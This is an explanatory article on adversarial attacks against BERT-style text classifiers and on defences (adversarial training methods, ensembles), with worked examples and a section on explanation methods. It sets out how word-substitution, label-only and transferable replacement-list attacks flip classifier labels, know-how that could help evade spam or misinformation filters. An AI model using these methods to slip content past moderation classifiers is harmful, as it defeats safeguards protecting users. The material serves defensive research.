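# Adversarial training and ensembles as defences for text classifiers, and their effect on explanations

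## Text classifiers, attacks on them, and explanations of their decisions

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of labels. Spam filters sort mail into spam and not spam, hate-speech detectors flag posts for review, and sentiment classifiers, which researchers usually study, label reviews as positive or negative. Since the late 2010s, researchers have shown repeatedly that a small rewording can make a classifier give the wrong label even though a human reader sees no change in meaning. Two defences are common. Adversarial training trains the classifier on altered texts, or on altered internal representations of texts, chosen to make it fail. An ensemble combines the outputs of several classifiers, its members, into one decision by voting or averaging. Both defences change the system whose decisions people may want explained, so an evaluation has to consider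 both how much robustness they add and whether people can still find out why the classifier decided as it did.

### From words to label probabilities

Most experiments in this field use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or a related model. BERT learns from ordinary text. The training program hides or swaps some of the words and adjusts the model until it predicts the originals well (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). To get a classifier, developers add a small output layer, the classifier head, and continue training on labelled examples.

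A tokeniser first splits the invented review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb." into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 entries in the original BERT). The review has nine words and a full stop, and the tokeniser adds a marker at each end, making twelve tokens. A rarer word such as "unwatchable" might be split into several pieces. The tokeniser then replaces each token with its integer index in the vocabulary.

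The model looks up a vector for each integer, here a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then mix each token's vector with those of the tokens around it, so "thin" ends up with a different vector in this review than it would in a recipe for thin pancakes. Older word-vector tables have one vector per word, regardless of the sentence.

The head uses only the vector of the opening marker, whose final values depend on the whole text. It multiplies those 768 numbers by a table of learned weights and gets one raw score per label. Suppose the scores are −0.6 for negative and 1.4 for positive. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum:

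$$p(\text{positive}) = \frac{e^{1.4}}{e^{-0.6} + e^{1.4}} = \frac{4.06}{4.60} \approx 0.88$$

The negative label gets the remaining 0.12, and the classifier outputs "positive". In a real example from Hugging Face's course page *Behind the pipeline*, a cheerful sentence gets raw scores of −1.56 for negative and 1.61 for positive, which become probabilities of 0.04 and 0.96.

Two synonyms can have different effects on the classifier's output. "Terrific" and "superb" have separate vocabulary entries and vectors. The vectors are probably close but not identical, and twelve layers can amplify a small difference. If replacing "superb" with "terrific" moved the raw scores to 0.3 for negative and 0.1 for positive, the positive probability would drop to 0.45 and the label would flip to negative.

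### What counts as an adversarial example

Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to a text x, and y for the text's true label. An altered text x′ is an adversarial example if

- f(x) = y, so the classifier was right before the change;
- the true label of x′ is still y;
- f(x′) ≠ y, so the classifier is wrong after it.

A program can check the classifier's two answers, but it cannot verify with certainty that the true label is unchanged. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore breaks this requirement into constraints that software or a panel of readers can test. The altered text may have to keep its meaning, stay grammatical, stay close to the original in spelling, or look unmodified. Which constraints matter depends on the attacker. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker must avoid grammatical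 errors, while a spammer may not mind them. Keeping the meaning usually keeps the label, but not always. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

Attacks work on units of different sizes. Applied to the invented review, the main types look like this:

- A character edit misspells a word: "The plot is thin but the acting is supreb." Readers correct the slip without effort, while the tokeniser produces unfamiliar pieces.
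- A synonym attack replaces words with near neighbours from a fixed list or a word-vector table: "The plot is thin but the acting is terrific." The surrounding sentence plays no part in drawing up the list, so the table may just as well offer "slim" for "thin".
- A context-aware attack uses a language model to find replacements that fit the sentence: "The plot is thin but the acting is great." Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024), in *Saliency Attention and Semantic Similarity-Driven Adversarial Perturbation*, set out the usual recipe, which blanks out the target word, has a model such as BERT rank possible fillers, and then weighs each filler's fit against its effect on the classifier. The trouble is that "awful" fits the blank as well as "great" does.
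- A paraphrase attack rewrites the whole sentence: "There isn't much of a story, but the cast is wonderful."

Some attacks also insert or delete words, and many mix several of these methods.

A common way to choose which word a word-level attack changes first is to mask each word in turn and record how far the raw score of the correct label falls. If masking "superb" causes the largest drop, taking the positive score from 1.4 to 0.2, the word has an importance of 1.2 and the attack starts with it.

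### What the attacker can see

That calculation assumes access to the classifier's scores. An attacker who also has the model's internals can do better by computing gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each number in each word's vector. An attacker who gets only labels learns nothing from a replacement until the label changes. The names for these situations vary. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, call access to scores "grey-box", whereas other papers call it "black-box".

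Hiding a classifier's scores from attackers seems to help little. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, attacked a BERT classifier of short film reviews, about 20 words long on average, with no more than 50 queries per review. Label-only attacks flipped the classifier's label for about 91% of the reviews. TextFooler, a synonym attack that uses scores, flipped 14% with the same limit and 73% with 150 queries, because it uses up queries ranking the words before it changes any. The label-only attacks first replace random words with random synonyms until the label changes, then use the remaining queries to restore original words or try better substitutes. This crude start gives a high success rate but damages the texts. With 50 queries, the new method, LBA, changed 14% of the words, compared with 22% to 31% for the older label-only attacks.

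### Three measures, and a check on meaning

Studies of robustness report three numbers. Suppose a classifier faces 100 texts and labels 90 of them correctly. Its clean accuracy is 90%. An attacker then tries to alter each of those 90 and succeeds with 72. The classifier still labels 18 of the 100 correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 18%. The attack success rate counts only the texts that the classifier had right to begin with: 72 out of 90, or 80%. The measures are tied together, since

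accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

which here gives 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18.

If human readers find that 45 of the 72 altered texts have changed or lost their meaning, only 27 adversarial examples remain. The attack success rate then drops to 30%, and accuracy under attack rises to 63%. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls this corrected figure the "real" attack success rate. Estimating it takes a lot of work because people have to read the texts, and most published figures come without it.

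The correction in the invented example is large, and measured corrections are often larger. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether altered reviews kept their meaning, with 4 standing for "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of GeneticAttack, another synonym attack, averaged 2.70. One of TextFooler's outputs turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which no longer reads as praise. The researchers then tightened TextFooler's limits on word and sentence similarity until readers on average roughly agreed that the meaning survived, and added a grammar checker. Against BERT on five datasets, the success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. A more thorough search raised the rate on film reviews only from 10.6% to 12.0%, while using over a hundred times as many queries. Such strict limits presumably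 also reject some rewordings that keep the meaning, so a careful attacker could do better than 5–15%. The drop in the success rate still suggests that much of TextFooler's original success came from changing what the reviews meant.

Fazla and colleagues met the same problem with a context-aware attack. On a fact-checking dataset, their BeamAttack fooled three classifiers on nearly every text. Human judges rated a sample of the altered texts and found that 7% kept their meaning, 63% had changed it and 30% were nonsense. However, 96% of the sample came from attacks on a single adversarially trained model, and an attack on a harder target may have to distort the text more. The label-only attacks of Guo and colleagues did better with human readers. Ten volunteers gave the original label to between 63% and 70% of altered short film reviews, depending on the attack. They would have disagreed with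 some labels on the unaltered reviews too, but the alterations probably caused most of the disagreement, since GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, labelled 91.5% of the originals correctly and only 61% to 66% of the altered versions.

An attack's success rate also depends on how extensively it searches for successful alterations. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares a search model before and after adversarial training. Training seemed to cut the attack success rate much more when the attack's search was small than when it was larger. A low success rate can therefore mean either that the classifier is robust or that the attack did not search enough.

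### How far undefended classifiers still fall

Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, measured how well a fairly patient attacker can do using only the classifier's scores. Their attack, GAversary, keeps a population of altered versions of one text, each stored as a list of word replacements. It favours the versions that bring the classifier closest to a mistake, mixes their replacements to produce new versions, and adds further replacements from a word-vector table. It repeats this until the label changes or it reaches the maximum number of generations. They tested it on film reviews with two labels and news items with four, against BERT and two older kinds of neural network. The success rates below are calculated from the two accuracies.

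| Classifier | Texts | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | film reviews | 84.24% | 19.51% | 77% | 21% |
| WordLSTM | film reviews | 77.86% | 7.04% | 91% | 20% |
| WordCNN | film reviews | 76.83% | 5.82% | 92% | 21% |
| BERT | news | 95.14% | 73.17% | 23% | 12% |
| WordLSTM | news | 91.63% | 62.08% | 32% | 13% |
| WordCNN | news | 91.57% | 56.89% | 38% | 13% |

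The attack on BERT needed an average of 133 queries per film review and 218 per news item. BERT was far more robust on news, probably because many words in a news item indicate its topic, while the sentiment of a one-sentence review can depend on one or two words.

Singh and colleagues checked similarity of meaning with software and report no human judgements, so the caution about TextFooler also applies here. Their printed examples are mixed. In one review, "whopping" replaced "dramatic", giving "naturally whopping piece of low-budget filmmaking". Most readers would still call that positive, though they would suspect that it had been altered. In a news item, "Congress" became "Senate", which changes a fact but not the topic label. If only texts that readers accept were counted, BERT's accuracy on film reviews would be above 19.51%, perhaps well above.

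Larger models are also vulnerable. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, label-only attacks flipped the labels that a small variant of GPT-4o gave to 72% of short film reviews, again within 50 queries. However, even LBA had to change a fifth of the words. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since.

Milder edits can fail to fool a classifier. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) reports that a spam classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, mostly kept its high spam probabilities after light substitutions, changes of spacing and the addition of a harmless phrase. This result is little evidence of how the classifier would perform against an attacker who searches for its weak spot. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026), which compared five detectors of fraudulent text messages, found that accuracy on unaltered messages did not reliably predict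 robustness.

### Explaining a single decision

An attacker choosing a word to replace and a moderator wondering why a filter blocked a post need nearly the same information about which words the decision depended on. BeamAttack uses LIME, an explanation method, to choose the words it targets. An attribution is an explanation that scores each word's influence on the decision, and there are several ways to compute one.

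*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a classifier's decision using only its inputs and outputs. LIME deletes random sets of words from the text, collects the classifier's output for each reduced version, and fits a weighted sum to the results, in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Versions closer to the original text count for more in the fit. The explanation consists of the weights of the few most influential words. It describes the classifier's behaviour only near this one text, and the weights can mislead if that behaviour is far from additive even there.

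Gradient attributions need the model's internals. The simplest takes the gradient of the training loss, a measure of the model's error, with respect to each word's vector and uses its length as the word's score. A gradient describes only an infinitely small change, however, and it can be close to zero for a decisive word if the classifier is already very sure. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), get round this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a blank input x′ (for text, vectors of zeros) to the real input x:

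$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here F is the output and i runs over the numbers in the word vectors. Summing over one word's numbers gives that word's score. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the real text and the output for the blank.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to a model's inputs. A word's score is the change in output when the word joins the text, averaged over every order in which the words could join. Suppose that only "thin" and "superb" matter in the invented review, and that the positive probability is 0.50 with both masked, 0.30 with "thin" alone, 0.94 with "superb" alone and 0.88 with both. "Superb" adds 0.44 if it comes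 first and 0.58 if it comes second, so it scores 0.51. "Thin" scores −0.13 by the same method, and the two scores sum to 0.38, the difference between 0.50 and 0.88. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other additive scores satisfy three conditions: the scores account for the whole output, absent words score zero, and a word's score never falls when its contribution grows. Exact values take a lot of computation, because nine words have 512 subsets and the number doubles with each further word, so in practice programs estimate the values from samples.

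A rationale is a short extract from the text offered as the reason for the decision, such as "the acting is superb" in a film review. Some systems extract it after the classifier has decided. Others choose the extract first and pass only that to the classifier, so the remaining words cannot affect the decision directly, although they may have influenced the choice of extract.

How good an explanation is depends on what one wants from it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's decision, from plausibility, how convincing it looks to people. The paper describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because they would learn to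 trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier worked.

An explanation can also be implausible but true of the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that told posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on unseen texts. The top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which were left over from message headers. These words are irrelevant to religious argument, but the classifier apparently relied on them, and a more plausible explanation would have hidden this fault. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

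Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human approval cannot measure faithfulness, since a person who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. Tests of faithfulness have to involve the model itself, for instance by deleting the highest-scoring words and checking whether the output changes. They also expect every method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies the model. They would prefer researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and on which models, tasks and inputs, rather than keep looking for counterexamples that show it is not perfectly faithful.

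## How adversarial training works on text

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it labels the training texts well. Adversarial training adds a search for alterations to those texts that make the current model fail. This search is the hard part with text, and methods differ mainly in how they do it.

### The min-max objective

A classifier's training loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The model gave the invented film review a 0.88 probability of being positive, so the loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. Replacing "superb" with "terrific" lowered that probability to 0.45, which raises the loss to about 0.80.

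Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the goal of adversarial training in one formula. They worked on images, but the text methods below use the same formula or a close relative:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its true label, δ for an alteration and S for the set of alterations the attacker may make. L is the loss, and E is an average over the data. The inner half, the maximum, keeps the weights fixed and looks for the allowed alteration with the highest loss, which is the attacker's problem. The outer half, the minimum, changes the weights to reduce that loss. In practice, a program attacks some training examples, takes a normal training step on the attacked versions, and then attacks the slightly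 changed model again. If "terrific" were the worst allowed change to the review, the outer half would change the weights to reduce the loss of 0.80 rather than the 0.13.

If the loss is close to zero for every alteration in S, no allowed attack can succeed. This guarantee holds only if the search finds the worst alteration or something close to it, and it doesn't cover alterations outside S. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the search is reliable for images. They started it from 100,000 random points around the same image, and the final losses were all similar. But a program can't change a word such as "superb" gradually, as it can when it makes a pixel one per cent brighter.

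### Why the search cannot be exhaustive

Suppose a text has N words and each word has M acceptable substitutes. Each position then has M + 1 options, including the original word, so the number of altered texts is

$$(M+1)^N - 1$$

where the 1 stands for the unaltered text. Twenty words with four substitutes each give 5²⁰ − 1, or about 95 trillion variants. A program that classified a thousand of them a second would need about 3,000 years for this one text, and its answer would be out of date after the next change to the weights. For the film reviews of IMDB, a standard dataset of much longer texts, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, put the average at 6¹⁰⁸, roughly a 1 followed by 84 zeros.

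Random sampling is a poor substitute for a directed search because the harmful combinations are rare. Dong and colleagues found that a classifier trained on random combinations did 46 percentage points worse under GeneticAttack on these reviews than one trained with their directed search.

### Training on altered texts: A2T

The most direct approach runs a real attack on the training texts. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed an attack cheap enough for this and called the whole procedure A2T, short for "Attacking to Training". It runs as follows:

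1. The program trains the model for one epoch, a single pass through the training data, on unaltered texts.
2. It shuffles the data and attacks one text after another until it has altered versions amounting to 20% of the training set. When an attack fails, it skips that text and tries another.
3. It trains the model for an epoch on the original and altered texts together.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 twice more, each time attacking the model as it now stands.

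Step 2 produces 4,000 altered reviews from the 20,000 film reviews that Yoo and Qi used for training, and the altered reviews make up a sixth of the mixture in step 3. Yoo and Qi found that attacking a larger share did not reliably make the model more robust. They attacked before each epoch rather than before each small batch of texts because the attack needs a second neural network, and the two networks together would not fit into a graphics processor's memory during training. As a result, by the end of an epoch, the model is training on texts altered to fool an earlier version of itself.

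The attack first ranks the words by importance. A2T runs the model once forwards to get the loss and once backwards to get the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's vector. A word's importance is the sum of the absolute values in its gradient. Masking each word in turn, as described earlier, would instead take one run of the model per word.

The program starts with the most important word and looks up its 20 nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors, which other researchers had adjusted so that neighbours are more often synonyms. It rejects any neighbour that is a different part of speech or whose vector has a cosine similarity below 0.8 to the original word's (1 means the two vectors point the same way). A version of DistilBERT trained to judge similarity of meaning then compares the whole altered text with the original, and the program rejects any candidate that scores below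 0.9. It keeps the remaining candidate that most reduces the probability of the correct label. If the label flips, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise the program moves to the next word, until it has changed 10% of the words or queried the model 200 times. On 1,000 film reviews, the attack took about a third as long as TextFooler.

The training objective adds the two losses:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, L(\theta, A(\theta, x, y), y)$$

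A(θ, x, y) is the altered text that the attack returns, and α sets how much the loss on that text counts. Setting α to 0 would give ordinary training. Yoo and Qi used α = 1, which weighs both losses equally, and did not tune it. For the invented review, the sum would be 0.13 + 0.80 = 0.93, so the altered version would have most of the influence on how the model's weights change.

A2T assumes an attacker who replaces a few words with near neighbours from a table like the one used in training. Every altered example is a text that someone could type, so people can read and check it. If a substitution changes the true label, though, the model is trained on a wrongly labelled example. Yoo and Qi also tried a variant, A2T-MLM, in which BERT generates the substitutes. If "awful", for example, passes the similarity check as a substitute for "superb", the altered review keeps the label "positive".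 The variant tended to lower clean accuracy, and mislabelled examples of this kind are a likely reason.

### Moving the word vectors: PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT

A2T has to run the model on every candidate text. A program that changes the word vectors directly can skip the candidates, since the gradient already gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes repeated steps in that direction:

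$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\left(\delta_t + \eta\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)$$

Here δ is the perturbation added to the word vectors, g is the gradient of the loss, and η is the step size. Dividing g by its length leaves only its direction. Π stands for projection, which shrinks the perturbation back to length ε if it has grown longer than that limit.

To illustrate one step, suppose each word vector has only two numbers. Let "superb" have the vector (0.8, 0.4), and hold the rest of the review fixed. Suppose also that the raw positive score exceeds the negative one by 1.5 times the first number plus 2.0 times the second. The difference is then 2.0, which gives a positive probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13.

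- The gradient of the loss is −(1 − 0.88) × (1.5, 2.0), or about (−0.18, −0.24).
- Its length is 0.30, and dividing by that gives the direction (−0.6, −0.8).
- With a step size of 0.5 and no earlier perturbation, δ becomes (−0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5.
- If the limit ε is 0.4, projection shrinks δ to (−0.24, −0.32).

The perturbed vector is (0.56, 0.08). The score difference there is 1.0, so the positive probability has dropped to 0.73 and the loss has risen to 0.31. The outer half then adjusts the weights. A training step with a learning rate of 1 would change them from (1.5, 2.0) to about (1.65, 2.02) and lower the loss at the perturbed point to 0.29.

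There is probably no word at (0.56, 0.08). BERT's table has 30,000 entries in a space of 768 dimensions, so almost every point is empty, and an attacker who types text can reach only the occupied ones. Some of the training may therefore fix failures that no text could cause. The limit can also exclude real synonyms. Suppose "splendid" has the vector (0.4, 0.1). It is 0.5 away from "superb", outside the limit of 0.4, but it would lower the positive probability to 0.69, further than the PGD step did.

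*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) claims that an attacker who changes word vectors is strictly stronger than one who has to write text, because the first can make changes that are impossible in text. This is true only if the limit on changes to the vectors is wide enough to include the words a text attacker would substitute, and a limit that wide may also include words with other meanings.

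PGD also takes a lot of computation. K steps require K forward and backward passes through the model, and a standard implementation trains only on the final perturbation. Each backward pass can also produce the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation, so FreeLB collects these gradients at every step, averages them, and updates the weights once at the end. This is like training on K perturbed copies of each text, beginning with the random starting point.

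*TAVAT* (Li and Qiu, 2020) changes FreeLB in two ways. First, it replaces the random noise from which FreeLB starts each search with a table of stored perturbations, one per vocabulary entry, because the same word appears in thousands of texts and may be vulnerable in a similar direction each time. Each search starts from the stored values and writes the new ones back after the last step. Second, FreeLB only limits the perturbation of the text as a whole, but TAVAT also scales each word's perturbation by how long it is relative to the longest one in the text. If "superb" has the longest perturbation and the one for "the" is a tenth as long, the program multiplies the perturbation of "the" by 0.1, which leaves more of the total for the words that matter. TAVAT adds these word-level perturbations to a FreeLB-style perturbation of the whole text.

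None of these methods needs a list of the attacker's synonyms. They rely instead on harmful rewordings resembling small movements of the vectors, which is doubtful for the reasons above. They were also not designed mainly for security. Zhu and colleagues explicitly set it aside and aimed for better results on unaltered texts. FreeLB raised BERT's score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and TAVAT raised it to 80.9, but such gains are weak evidence of resistance to an attacker.

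In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) tested all three methods with a software library's default settings: a starting perturbation of size 0.05, five steps of 0.03 and a limit of 1. If the steps follow the formula above, the perturbation cannot exceed 0.20, so the limit has no effect and the small number of steps determines how hard the training is.

### Staying among the synonyms: ASCC and DNE

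Restricting the direction of perturbations can bring them closer to real text. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) introduced a form of PGD that pushes a word's vector only towards the vectors of nearby words. Dong and colleagues went further and restricted the whole region in which the vector can move. They compared three shapes that could represent a word's possible substitutes. A ball around the word may miss some of them. A box with sides parallel to the axes, used in interval bound training, contains them all but also a lot of empty space. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. For three words with two-dimensional vectors, it is the triangle between them.

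Any point in the hull is a mixture of the synonyms' vectors, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. For example, if "superb" is at (0.8, 0.4), "splendid" at (0.4, 0.1) and "great" at (0.9, 0.0), weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the point (0.70, 0.23). ASCC, the method of Dong and colleagues, searches for the most harmful weights by following the gradient. It produces the weights with a softmax, which keeps them positive and adding up to one, so the search stays inside the hull.

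A mixture is still not a word, so ASCC adds a penalty on the entropy of the weights, −Σ w ln w, to its search. The entropy is 1.03 for this mixture and 0 for a single word. The penalty pulls the search towards the corners of the triangle, where the real words are, and it seems to help. It raised one film-review classifier's accuracy from 61.6% to 75.7% under PWWS, a synonym attack that replaces the most influential words first, but the gain under GeneticAttack was only about three points. ASCC also replaces the usual loss on the perturbed text with the loss on the original text plus a penalty for any difference between the classifier's output probabilities for the two texts.

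*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of region in a method called DNE. It draws random weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates positive numbers that add up to one, then improves them by gradient steps. When the trained model classifies a new text, DNE again draws random mixtures, 16 in the main experiments, and averages the model's outputs, giving more weight to the confident ones. This resembles an ensemble, except that all the outputs come from one model.

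DNE mixes in synonyms at random at test time, so if an attacker has already replaced "superb" with "splendid", it mixes in synonyms of "splendid", some of which are not synonyms of "superb". DNE therefore trains on a larger hull that includes synonyms of synonyms, at less than half the weight. The larger hull was its most important component. On film reviews, the full method kept 75.4% accuracy under GeneticAttack. Removing the larger hull lowered accuracy by 45 points, removing the gradient steps lowered it by 35, and removing the averaging lowered it by 9.

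Both methods assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. This was true in the experiments because Dong and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both took their synonym lists from GeneticAttack, one of the attacks they defended against. Wang and Lin object that in practice a defender cannot count on knowing how an attacker will find substitutes. The methods also assume that every point in the hull keeps the text's meaning, which is false whenever the list contains a word that doesn't suit the sentence, such as "slim" as a substitute for "thin" in "a thin plot".

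### Broader evidence, or the attack's habits

There is good reason to expect adversarial training to make a classifier rely on more of the text. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, worked out the argument for simple classifiers that add up a score for each feature, such as each word in an email. They assume an opponent deletes the K most useful features from every training example, and they train the classifier to minimise the resulting loss. Suppose three words add 3, 0.5 and 0.5 to an email's spam score. Deleting the strongest leaves a score of 1. If the same total were split evenly, at about 1.33 per word, deleting any one word would leave 2.67. Training against the worst deletion therefore favours spreading the score evenly. In a test on artificial data with one dominant feature, a standard classifier made more errors the more often that feature was missing, while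 the error rate of the classifier trained against deletions stayed roughly constant.

A model can learn to resist synonym substitution, unlike word deletion, by treating "superb", "splendid" and "terrific" as the same word and still relying on that word alone. There is some evidence that this happens. Yoo and Qi found that A2T training reduced the distance between BERT's summary vectors for original and altered texts under all six attacks they tried. In ASCC and DNE the merging is nearly built in, because each training step moves the vectors of all the synonyms in the mixture together. Dong and colleagues froze the word vectors that ASCC had learned and trained a new classifier on top of them without adversarial training. It kept 73.4% accuracy on film reviews under GeneticAttack, compared with 7.9% for a classifier with standard word vectors. Much of the protection was therefore in the word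 vectors.

Merging too many words lowers accuracy, because chains of near-synonyms connect words that differ in meaning. When Dong and colleagues gave every group of words connected this way a single representation, no synonym swap could change the classifier's prediction, but clean accuracy fell to 71.3%, compared with 82.5% for ASCC.

A less welcome possibility is that the model mainly learns what the attack's output looks like. In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran six word-level attacks on three kinds of classifier and counted how often the word pairs in each text occurred in the training data. In 93.5% of the adversarial examples, the average count was lower than in the original. One attack turned "impressed by" into "stunning by", which did not occur in the training data. The high percentage is unsurprising, because almost any replacement for a word the writer chose will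 produce rarer pairs. But when Lu and colleagues replaced words at random, classifiers did worse on texts whose word combinations became rarer than on texts whose combinations became more common.

They then repeated hull-based training, but instead of following the gradient of the loss, the program favoured synonyms that made the word pairs rarer. This rule uses no information about where the classifier is weak, yet average accuracy under three attacks was 69.3% on film reviews and 85.5% on news, against 68.2% and 86.1% for training with the gradient. Undefended classifiers scored 10.7% and 59.1%. Much of what classifiers learn from hull-based training may therefore be how to handle unusual word combinations. That is useful against synonym attacks, which constantly produce such combinations, but may help little against a fluent paraphrase made of common phrases.

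Training a model against one kind of attack often fails to protect it against another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* shows this for models that score texts instead of labelling them, including one that reorders search results. Training that model on simple slips, such as swapped letters and repeated words, reduced the success rate of attacks using such slips from 94% to 76%, but the success rate of attacks that inserted an unrelated sentence rose slightly, from 21% to 23%. Training on inserted sentences reduced the success rate of insertion attacks to 0.2% but did not protect against slips, whose success rate rose to 96%. Combining four training methods brought the success rate to 81% for slips and 0.3% for inserted sentences.

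## How ensembles work, and what laboratory tests of them found

Adversarial training is meant to remove a classifier's weaknesses. An ensemble can work without removing them if its members have different weaknesses, because a rewording that fools one member then fails against the others. How well this works depends on how the ensemble combines its members' answers and, above all, on how often the members fail on the same texts.

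### Combining the members' answers

Suppose three spam filters give a message spam probabilities of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.05, and the threshold for flagging is 0.5. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.40, so the ensemble lets the message through. Majority vote counts each filter once, no matter how far its probability is from the threshold, and flags the message by two votes to one. A flag-if-any rule also flags it, since one vote is enough. A flag-only-if-all rule lets it through because the third filter did not flag it.

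Suppose an attacker's rewordings fool each filter 30% of the time and the filters fail independently. Under majority vote, a message gets through if at least two of the three filters fail. Exactly two fail with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189 and all three with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, for a total of 21.6%. Flag-if-any fails only when all three filters fail, which happens 2.7% of the time. Flag-only-if-all fails when any filter fails, which happens 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% of the time, more than twice the rate for a single filter.

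If the three filters always fail on the same messages, they are no better than one filter, and 30% of the attacks succeed under every rule. Real ensembles fall between this case and fully independent failure. The middle column of the table is calculated for filters that fail together on half of the messages and independently on the other half. The last column is calculated for filters that each wrongly flag 1% of legitimate messages, independently of the others.

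| Rule | Evasion, independent failures | Evasion, half shared | Evasion, always shared | False alarms, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single filter | 30% | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| Majority vote | 21.6% | 26% | 30% | 0.03% |
| Flag-if-any | 2.7% | 16% | 30% | 3% |
| Flag-only-if-all | 65.7% | 48% | 30% | 0.0001% |

Flag-if-any stops the most attacks but triples the false alarms. With 10,000 legitimate messages a day, it would block about 300, compared with 100 for a single filter and about three for majority vote. Probability averaging has no row in the table because its result depends on each filter's confidence as well as which filters fail.

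These figures are for an attacker who tries one rewording per message. An attacker who could make 20 independent attempts, each with a 2.7% chance, would succeed at least once 42% of the time. An adaptive attack does better, because it queries the whole ensemble and uses each answer to choose the next change. A test that only replays texts made to fool one member is weak evidence of how well the ensemble would resist an adaptive attack.

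### Whether an attack on one model fools another

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, measured how often texts that fool one classifier also fool others. Their 63 classifiers included BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT, as well as older convolutional networks and LSTMs that read words, characters or both. They attacked each model with PWWS and GeneticAttack, then tested 500 of the texts that fooled it on every other model.

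On news items under the PWWS attack, word-based models that used the same kind of word vectors shared 46% to 50% of their failures. Only about 22% of the texts made to fool word-based models also fooled character-based ones, and about 17% fooled the BERT family. Around 34% of the texts made to fool the BERT family also fooled word-based models, twice the rate in the other direction. Yuan and colleagues found that the BERT models spread their attention over more words, which may be why changing a few keywords often fails to fool them.

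To find out which differences between models reduce transfer most, Yuan and colleagues compared each with a baseline, the transfer between two copies of a model trained from different random starting points. On news under PWWS, a different way of splitting text into tokens lowered transfer by 29 percentage points, a different architecture by 20, different word vectors by 9 and a different number of layers by 7. Under GeneticAttack, the reductions were only 3.0, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3 points, in the same order. An ensemble that mixes character-based and word-based members may therefore gain a lot against one attack and almost nothing against another.

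Ensemble members trained on the same texts also learn the same chance patterns in them. Yuan and colleagues used an ensemble of six models to compile a list of word replacements that tend to cause errors, such as "glorious" to "splendiferous" in positive reviews. An attacker can apply the list without querying the target. Averaged over the 63 models, it had a success rate of 69% on news and 88% on film reviews, compared with 69% and 92% for PWWS, which needed 176 and 98 queries per text. Success rates against BERT were lower, at 33% and 58%. The list could change up to 30% of the words, and some replacements, such as "average" to "mediocre", alter the meaning, so the true rates are probably lower. A simpler list, based only on how often each word occurs with each label in the training data, still reached 40% and 79%, which suggests that much of what the models share comes from the data rather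 than from their design.

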